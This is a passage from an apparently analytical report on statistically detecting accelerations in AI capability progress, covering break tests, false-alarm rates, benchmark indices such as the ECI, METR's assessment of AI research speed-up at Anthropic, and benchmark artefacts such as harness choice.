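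Scores and dates also change when Epoch AI updates the data. In the table from Epoch AI's December analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro has a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024, which made it a record. The September 2026 table lists two versions of the model, one from May 2024 with a score of 127.2 and one from September 2024 with 132.7. The earlier table had apparently combined the better score with the earlier date, which put a false record right next to the estimated break. If we replace this record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best date for the hinge moves only from 8 April to about the beginning of May, so the error did not create the break.

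Revisions to the newest models' scores affect the current slope more directly. When Claude Fable 5 took the record, ProPakistani, a news site, reported ECI scores of 161 for it and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, those scores had risen to 162.5 and 161.7. Since both models are near the end of the reasoning series, these two revisions alone raise its slope by about 0.6 points a year.

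## Using a break test as an alarm

A company or regulator that wants to notice an acceleration as it happens has to repeat the break test whenever a new model comes out, whereas an analyst studying a finished series needs to run it only once. Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely, and only the last few records can show a recent acceleration.

### Repeated tests on a growing series

A 5% critical value keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% for a single test. Suppose an analyst tests whether the average of normally distributed data differs from zero, and repeats the test as the data come in. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with five equally spaced tests and 19% with ten. The risk grows more slowly than for tests on separate benchmarks because each test reuses the earlier data, but an analyst who keeps testing forever will eventually get a false alarm.

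The higher critical value for an unknown break date accounts for searching across dates within one test, but not for repeating that search after the next release.

The other difficulty is that the slope after a recent break rests on very few points. Suppose a frontier index rises steadily by 15 points a year, a new record arrives every two months, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the analyst fits a separate line to the latest records, its slope has the following standard error:

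| Records in the latest segment | Time covered | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 8.5 points a year |
| 7 | 1 year | 2.3 points a year |
| 13 | 2 years | 0.9 points a year |

Even when nothing has changed, the slope will appear to have at least doubled about 4% of the time with three records, and each release gives the analyst another chance to make this error. With seven records, this will practically never happen. An alarm based only on the slope ratio ignores this difference.

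### Simulated accelerations

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used synthetic data to measure how quickly its method would notice a sudden acceleration. The simulation works as follows:

1. Draw release dates at random from a period, for example 600 models between 2020 and 2030.
2. Give each model a capability from a trend that rises by ΔC a year until a break, such as the start of 2027, and by N × ΔC a year afterwards. Add normally distributed noise, for example with a standard deviation of 0.05 units.
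3. Create 30 benchmarks whose difficulties rise by ΔC a year throughout, also with noise.
4. Compute the scores, keep a random quarter of the benchmarks for each model, and drop scores below 5% or above 95%.
5. Estimate the capabilities from these scores and fit two line segments, mainly to the frontier models, with the break date left open. Raise the alarm if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold, which was 2 when the researchers applied the method to real data.

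The researchers varied the noise from half to four times a baseline level. According to the main text, they also tried accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, affecting either 25% or all of the models. The appendix instead lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and gives the smaller share of models as 10%. According to the appendix, they also varied the number of models from 40 to 120 a year and benchmarks from 2 to 10 a year. The appendix bases the trend on the observed pace of 0.55 units a year, but its example values imply 0.35. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore check the published code.

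When all the models accelerated twofold under baseline noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which was 4.1 times as long on average at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

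When there was no acceleration, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. The paper refers to a detailed analysis of these false positives in its appendix, but the appendix does not contain one.

The researchers conclude that the method is useful for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation but needs to be combined with other evidence. They suggest that methods from time series analysis and sequential testing could make it more reliable.

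The detection time also deserves some caution. Doubling a growth rate of 0.55 units a year adds an extra 0.09 units in two months and 0.14 in three, which is noticeable if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 but not if it is 0.20. Because false alarms were so common, some of the quick detections may have been false alarms that came just after the break by chance, which might partly explain why the size of the acceleration mattered so little. The example also has 60 models a year, while Epoch AI's extended data for its December 2025 analysis had about 37, and a single company releases far fewer.

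The method would not have raised an alarm about the acceleration in 2024, since the estimated slope ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold.

### What an alarm implies

The probability that a particular alarm is false is not the same as the false-alarm rate, because it also depends on how common real accelerations are and how often the test detects them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, and the test detects 90% of real accelerations. Among 1,000 such situations, 100 contain an acceleration, and the test detects 90 of them. The other 900 produce 342 false alarms if the false alarm rate is 38%. Of the 432 alarms, 90 (21%) are real.

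| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 67% |
| 14% | 126 | 90 | 42% |
| 38% | 342 | 90 | 21% |
| 54% | 486 | 90 | 16% |

At a rate of 38%, an alarm therefore raises the probability of an acceleration only from 10% to 21%. This could justify a closer look at the data, but hardly an expensive policy change. If other evidence had already led the analyst to put the probability at 50%, the same alarm would raise it to 70%.

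Lowering the false-alarm rate usually also makes the test miss more real accelerations. If the detection rate fell to 70% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm would still have a 61% chance of being real, far better than 21%.

### Setting the threshold by simulation

An analyst can set the threshold by simulating what the alarm would do if progress were steady:

1. Fit a trend without a break to the current data, and estimate each benchmark's slope, difficulty and noise.
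2. Draw artificial capabilities from this trend at the real release dates. To cover the coming year, add future releases with gaps like those in the recent past.
3. Convert the capabilities to scores on the analyst's own benchmarks. Leave the same cells empty as in the real table, and use each benchmark only from the date it became available.
4. Replay the monitoring. After each release, refit the index, run the break test on the data available by then, and record the largest test statistic of the whole period.
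5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold.
6. Add a doubling of the slope to the simulation, to see how often and how soon the alarm would detect it.

If the simulation is realistic, the chance of a false alarm during the whole monitoring period is 5%. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of this rate is about 0.7 percentage points.

Suppose the largest slope ratio exceeds 2 in 380 of the 1,000 runs and 3.2 in 50 of them. A threshold of 3.2 would give a false-alarm rate of 5% but miss most real doublings. Dividing the change in slope by its standard error works better, because a steep line through three records then counts for less than one through ten. Requiring a minimum number of records after the break also helps, although it delays the alarm.

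The result also depends on the no-break model, because records that follow a random walk need a higher threshold than records that scatter independently around a trend. An analyst who cannot tell which model is right can simulate both and use the higher threshold. The shape of the noise is uncertain too. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the residuals passed one test for normality but failed three others. Simulations are safer if they draw noise from the real residuals and include errors that affect all benchmarks at once.

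Some methods are designed for repeated checks. One is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which manufacturers use for quality control. After each new record, the analyst takes the actual gain minus the predicted gain, measured in standard deviations, subtracts an allowance such as 0.5, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. Differences of 0.8, 1.4, −0.2, 1.9 and 2.0 would take the total from zero to 0.3, 1.2, 0.5, 1.9 and 3.4, so an alarm set at 4 would not have gone off yet.

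With independent, normally distributed differences, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 340 records and takes about eight records to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation. If an index rises by 15 points a year and sets a record every two months, doubling the pace adds 2.5 points per record. If the gains also have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the chart would take more than a year to detect the doubling, much longer than the estimate of two to three months.

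### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic already uses a slope ratio in its safety policy. It calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, and reports the trend in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. To assess Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line to the scores of eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, and Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above. Because Opus 4.7 did not score higher than Mythos Preview, it did not enter the slope ratio directly.

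Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

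By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

A break test can help show whether the first condition is met, but the policy does not require a statistically significant break. Anthropic can also act on what it expects, so it does not have to wait until enough new models have come out for the test.

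In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its position in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic first said in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a further amendment on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met it, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that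 both can be true, since the card assesses one model and the filing also looks ahead.

### METR's assessment and the differing figures

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The blogger thezvi quotes the main estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

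The data site Globaia gives the two slopes as about 15 and 29 points a year. The first is close to the pace of the public ECI since 2024, so the rise to 29 would add to the earlier acceleration.

The published figures differ mainly because they use different models and methods:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
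| METR, AECI trend for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 or 3) |

METR attributes the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 to its data on newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Thezvi argues that a one-time step at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could still explain the data from the released models alone. The case for a steeper slope therefore relies heavily on a few recent models that outsiders cannot test.

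The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty. METR's interval spans the threshold of 2, so we cannot tell from the index alone whether Anthropic has crossed it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports an even wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, from different ways of analysing the benchmarks.

The drop to 1.4 with other developers' models is more important. According to Globaia, METR considers two explanations. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, part of its speed-up was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. Suppose the overall frontier rises by a steady 15 points a year, and in one year Anthropic goes from 5 points behind it to 5 points ahead. Anthropic's own index would rise by 25 points that year, even though the frontier did not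 accelerate.

The earlier slope is uncertain too. Infobae reports that METR cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, a current pace of 29 would be 1.6 times as fast. METR also warns that the index focuses on tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. But the estimate could be too low if further automation speeds up research again.

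The public ECI may also have started to rise above its earlier trend. Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, while Epoch AI's September trend would predict about 168 by the middle of that month. But this is only one model, and the index has been refitted since September, which lowered GPT-4's score from 126 to 122. An analyst would have to recompute the trend on the new data before comparing the score with it.

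### Attributing an acceleration to AI

A break in the factor does not show what caused it. The index would look the same whether AI had sped up research or Anthropic had used much more compute, hired more researchers, found better data or trained its models more heavily for the benchmarks. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs data on each possible cause.

METR had access to much of this. Thezvi's extracts list training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, amounts of code and about 15 interviews. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that none of these can explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

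The date of this break is a poor guide to its cause. The AECI became steeper around October 2025, but METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role then. Anthropic's measure of automation fits this view. According to Globaia, the company divided its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. The share that Claude led, with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude-led work was therefore probably too rare to start an acceleration in October 2025, although AI assistance to human researchers was already common.

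Claude produced these ratings, so they need an independent check. They matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task gave it the same rating only 35% of the time.

Staff surveys suggest a much larger effect. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae, METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would be only 1.85 times as fast.

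METR (2026) had already criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The problems included a small sample, coarse answer options and a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as negative. METR recommended better surveys and more indicators that could give earlier warning. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

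Outsiders can check only part of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

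The 80% estimate also makes the wording of the threshold matter. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) That would be too little if AI had to double the pace by itself. In Cotra's summary, however, overall progress has to double, and the acceleration only has to be plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

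Globaia cites a less dramatic explanation from writers at the publication Scheme, who think one bigger training run may have caused a jump, with a real speed-up of only 1.2 to 1.5 times. Scores from more models could help test this. After a one-off jump, they would stay about the same distance above the old trend, whereas with a lasting acceleration the distance would keep growing.

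## Whether a shared shift is more credible than a jump on one benchmark

A shift in the shared factor is usually better evidence of general progress than a jump on one benchmark, because many separate errors would have to go in the same direction to produce a false shift. This advantage shrinks if the benchmarks share sources of error. The factor can also barely move when AI models make an important advance in one field.

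### How averaging protects the factor

Suppose 20 equally informative benchmarks each measure capability with an independent error of variance 1. The standard error is 1 for a single benchmark and 1/√20, or 0.22, for the average of all 20. If a new model is truly one unit above the trend, its expected score on a single benchmark is one standard error above the trend, and chance alone would produce a score at least that high 16% of the time. Its expected average across all 20 benchmarks is 4.5 standard errors above the trend.

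Averaging also limits the effect of cheating and leaks. If one benchmark's questions leak and a model's score on it rises by 2, the average of the 20 scores rises by only 0.1.

A jump on one benchmark can imply a large rise in the common factor or almost none, depending on the other scores. Suppose 20 benchmarks each have a variance of one and a loading of 0.9, and a new model scores two standard deviations higher than expected on one of them. If we know nothing else and the scores are normally distributed, our best estimate is that the factor has risen by 1.8. If we also know that the other 19 scores are exactly as expected, the estimate falls to 0.11.

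Real indices have less protection than this, because most models have far fewer than 20 scores. The dataset in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has an average of 7.4 scores per model. With that many equally weighted scores, the standard error is 0.37 and a leak worth 2 units moves the average by 0.27. Real weights also aren't equal. Epoch AI says in its FAQ on the ECI that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability, so a leak from a hard benchmark could distort the index more than a leak from an easy one.

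Still, someone who relies on a single benchmark often doesn't know how large its error is. Zhu cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 benchmarks reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

### Predicting a measure outside the index

If the factor captures more than the quirks of its own benchmarks, it should predict results on other tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked this with METR's time horizon, which was not one of its 38 benchmarks. The researchers fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using a random 60% of the models. The line's R² on the remaining 40% was 0.85.

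They then tried to predict the time horizon from each benchmark alone. They left out 20 of the 38 benchmarks because fewer than five of the models scored on each also had a time horizon. The median R² of the other 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97 with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had a negative R², meaning they predicted worse than guessing the average for every model. This is odd for SWE-bench Verified, since METR's tasks also involve a lot of programming, and it suggests that some of these results are mostly noise.

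The comparison favours the factor, but the samples are very small. Six single benchmarks did better than the factor, each with at most 13 models, about half as many as the factor had. The factor's R² of 0.85 therefore seems to come from about ten held-out models. If we treat it as an ordinary squared correlation among ten independent models, its 95% interval is roughly 0.49 to 0.96, which includes the median for single benchmarks.

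The factor can also place old and new models on one scale, an advantage that has little to do with averaging. A single benchmark usually separates models only within a narrow range. R² tends to be higher when the models differ more, so some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.62 may come from the factor's wider range. Both measures rise over time, so predicting the level well does not show that the factor would correctly predict a change of pace.

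### Errors that the benchmarks share

The calculation for 20 benchmarks assumed independent errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ (rho), the standard error of the average of n benchmarks is

√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

| Number of benchmarks | Independent errors | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

With a correlation of 0.3, 20 benchmarks are only as informative as three independent ones. An advance of one unit is then 1.7 standard errors above the trend, instead of the 4.5 it would be if all 20 were independent. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because the standard error can never fall below √0.3, or about 0.55.

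A shared error distorts the trend only if it grows over time or appears with a new type of model, which could happen in several ways.

The people who build an index choose its benchmarks with current models in mind. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI prioritizes benchmarks that test economically valuable tasks, are not yet saturated and are widely used. These criteria are sensible, but developers have the most reason to prepare for widely used benchmarks. More than half of the benchmarks in the paper came out in 2024 or 2025, so the mix of tests changed at about the same time as the models.

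According to the paper, its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Mathematics and code suit reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI notes, so one training method can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. These gains may be real, but they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about AI in general.

Suppose 12 of 20 benchmarks test mathematics or code, and progress on these rises from one unit a year to two while the other eight continue at one. Average progress across all 20 then rises by 60%. An analyst who leaves out one benchmark at a time will see almost no difference, because at least 11 of the accelerating benchmarks always remain. Leaving out all 12 shows that progress on the other benchmarks has not changed.

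### Whether the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other

Epoch AI describes the 2024 acceleration in METR's time horizon as similar to the pattern in the ECI. Agreement between two measures is valuable evidence if their errors are independent. These two come from different organisations and use different tasks and units, but they cover many of the same models and both include a lot of programming.

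Suppose each measure shows a break 80% of the time after a real acceleration and 20% of the time when progress is steady. A break in one measure is then 4 times as likely after an acceleration as under steady progress, and breaks in two independent measures are 16 times as likely. Now suppose that, when progress is steady, there is a 15% chance of an artefact that creates a break in both measures, while other false breaks remain independent and each measure's total false-break rate stays at 20%. Breaks in both measures are then only 4.2 times as likely after an acceleration, so the second measure adds almost no evidence.

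In the Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that such an artefact may explain the 2024 breaks. Tests that require many steps of reasoning became more important in both measures just as reasoning models arrived.

In the ECI, this would have happened through new benchmarks. Many benchmarks from around 2024 tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The meaning of "general capability" could then have shifted towards reasoning, and the fit would have treated gains specific to reasoning as a general advance. The fit would also have given the new benchmarks steep slopes. Lewis found that slopes for benchmarks from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as for older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty in the fit. WeirdML, which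 showed no acceleration, has a low slope, as this explanation would predict.

The time horizon uses a fixed set of tasks, so the explanation must be different. About a quarter of the tasks come from SWAA, a set of very short software actions, and most of the others come from HCAST, a set of longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success on tasks of different lengths to find the length at which it succeeds half the time. Lewis points out that models' overall scores began to rise faster once they reached about 25%, roughly where progress moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

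Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because they require many steps to go right. Suppose a model's chance of completing one step rises from 90% to 95%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%, a gain of 25 percentage points instead of five. The difference is much smaller in log-odds, which rise by 0.75 for the single step and 1.03 for the whole task, but the gain on the longer task is still 37% larger.

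Lewis also shows that, because of the mix of tasks, a model can appear less capable when it becomes more reliable on short, easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks, and changing all these failures to successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%. This happens because the fit uses one curve for short and long tasks. The extra successes make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

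Steeper benchmarks do not by themselves make progress look faster, because the ECI corrects for differences in steepness by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark. Even without that correction, new benchmarks 1.5 times as steep as the old ones would produce an apparent speed-up of 50%, while the estimate for the ECI was 85%. Benchmarks twice as steep could explain the whole speed-up, but only if the fit made no correction at all. The main risk is that reasoning models score differently on the new benchmarks from other models of equal capability, which the invariance checks would detect.

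Lewis accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive, because it would look the same if the new benchmarks really were steeper and the ECI handled them correctly. The slopes of older benchmarks could also be low because most of the scores come from recent models, which are too close to the ceiling on easy tests to reveal a steep slope. Lewis did not refit the index on separate groups of benchmarks, because sparser data could hide a real change in the rate of progress.

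A commenter on the post suggested scoring each model only on benchmarks that came out before it did. Lewis, who had raised the objection about new benchmarks, replied that the ECI's acceleration would probably survive this with only a small reduction. For the time horizon, an analyst could use only the HCAST tasks and see whether the 2024 bend disappears. This would require enough models from before the bend that could complete at least some of the tasks.

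The objection seems to refute the claim that the two measures independently confirm each other, but not the claim that progress accelerated. If models did suddenly improve at long chains of reasoning, an upward bend in the trend on reasoning tests reflects real progress, though other abilities may not have sped up by the same amount.

### A real advance that the factor barely registers

Averaging reduces the effect of a real improvement on one benchmark just as much as it reduces the effect of a leak. If the average of 20 scores rises by 0.1, an analyst cannot tell from the average alone whether one score rose by 2 or all 20 rose by 0.1.

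In May 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models were performing above its trend for cyber capability. But according to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier was still on the straight line it had followed since September 2024.

A jump on one benchmark can be real even if the common factor shows no clear shift. The 2025 dataset behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had only one benchmark devoted to cybersecurity, Cybench. In an equally weighted average of 38 benchmarks, a jump of 2 on Cybench would add 0.05, and nothing for a model with no Cybench score. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores even if they are very capable in their field.

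A steady ECI is therefore weak evidence that cyber capability is rising at its old pace. Someone protecting a power grid should give more weight to the Institute's tests, which measure the relevant skill. They could also check whether another evaluator finds the same change on different tasks. Lewis also suggests looking at more concrete signs of cyber risk, such as real incidents, insurance premiums and newly published vulnerabilities. These depend on attackers and defenders as well as on AI, so they may lag behind changes in capability.

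Whether the shared factor stayed on trend also depends on which models it covers. thezvi reports that the speed-up METR found in Anthropic's own index was much clearer when internal models were included. So the cyber results might have been an early sign of a broader acceleration rather than an advance in one field. The public ECI was not enough to tell which at the time.

### A jump that depended on the test software

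ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps available as it works.

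Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July. On the log-odds scale, Astra leads it by 1.4 with the first score and by 7.7 with the second, so the choice of harness makes the jump more than five times as large for the same model.

The Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score, so it is the better figure for a claim about the pace of progress. The higher score is useful to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features. Comparing older models on the standard harness with Astra on the other harness would be a mistake. An evaluator could retest earlier models with an equally good system for managing information to find out how much of the gain comes from Astra itself.

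Even the lower score is a large jump in less than two months, but Astra's overall ECI was close to the existing trend. Astra may be a real advance on this type of task, or OpenAI may have prepared it especially well for such environments. We can't tell which from the score alone, and either could have happened without faster progress in general.

### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

An outside measure is most useful if it does not share the benchmarks' likely errors. Results from real work are one option. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

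This is good evidence that the agents became more useful, although the figures are OpenAI's own estimates. It doesn't show that progress accelerated, because two dates give only one rate of improvement, with nothing to compare it to. A change in the mix of tasks could also raise the overall success rate. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents didn't improve.

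*AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has also proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower values are better. Base models have not yet been trained to reason and follow instructions. If the factor sped up while their perplexity kept falling at its old rate, the cause would more likely be that later training, better tools or the benchmarks themselves.

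However, perplexity would miss real gains from the later training, and Lewis notes that prediction accuracy is not proportional to capability. A steady trend in perplexity therefore would not show that the acceleration in the factor was not real. The comparison would also need to use the same text for every model, and that text should not be in any model's training data.

Lewis considers economic data the least bad summary of AI progress because people care directly about output, wages and unemployment. But these figures change slowly and have many causes besides AI. Revenue reacts faster, but it also depends on prices, marketing and chip supply. One commenter on the post calculates that, if current growth continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years, so revenue trends are also an unreliable guide to the future.

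### What different patterns of evidence support

| Pattern | What it supports | What else could explain it | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark jumps | Better performance on that test with that set-up | Leaked questions, targeted training or a different harness | Retest old and new models with the same harness on unpublished questions |
| Several benchmarks in one domain shift | Faster progress in that domain | A shared task format, or preparation for that kind of test | Use different tasks from another evaluator, then look for effects in real work |
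| Benchmarks in all domains shift | Faster progress on the abilities that the benchmarks cover | New benchmarks, better tools or broad preparation for tests | Test for invariance, leave out one domain at a time, and score models on older benchmarks |
| Benchmarks in all domains and an outside measure shift | Faster progress that extends beyond the benchmarks | Errors that the outside measure shares with the index, or a change in how people collect it | Compare its pace before and after the break, and check that its tasks and definitions stayed the same |

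The evidence for general acceleration gets stronger from the first row to the last, but an earlier row may provide the best evidence for a particular decision. A regulator concerned about cyberattacks would have good reason to act on the second pattern without waiting for the third. The domain result can even be more precise. Five cyber benchmarks with independent errors give a standard error of 0.45, compared with 0.58 for 20 general benchmarks whose errors correlate at 0.3.

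The 2024 acceleration falls somewhere between the second and third patterns, because the evidence for it comes mostly from mathematics and programming. The time horizon also supports an acceleration, but it shares too much with the ECI to count as the outside measure in the fourth pattern.
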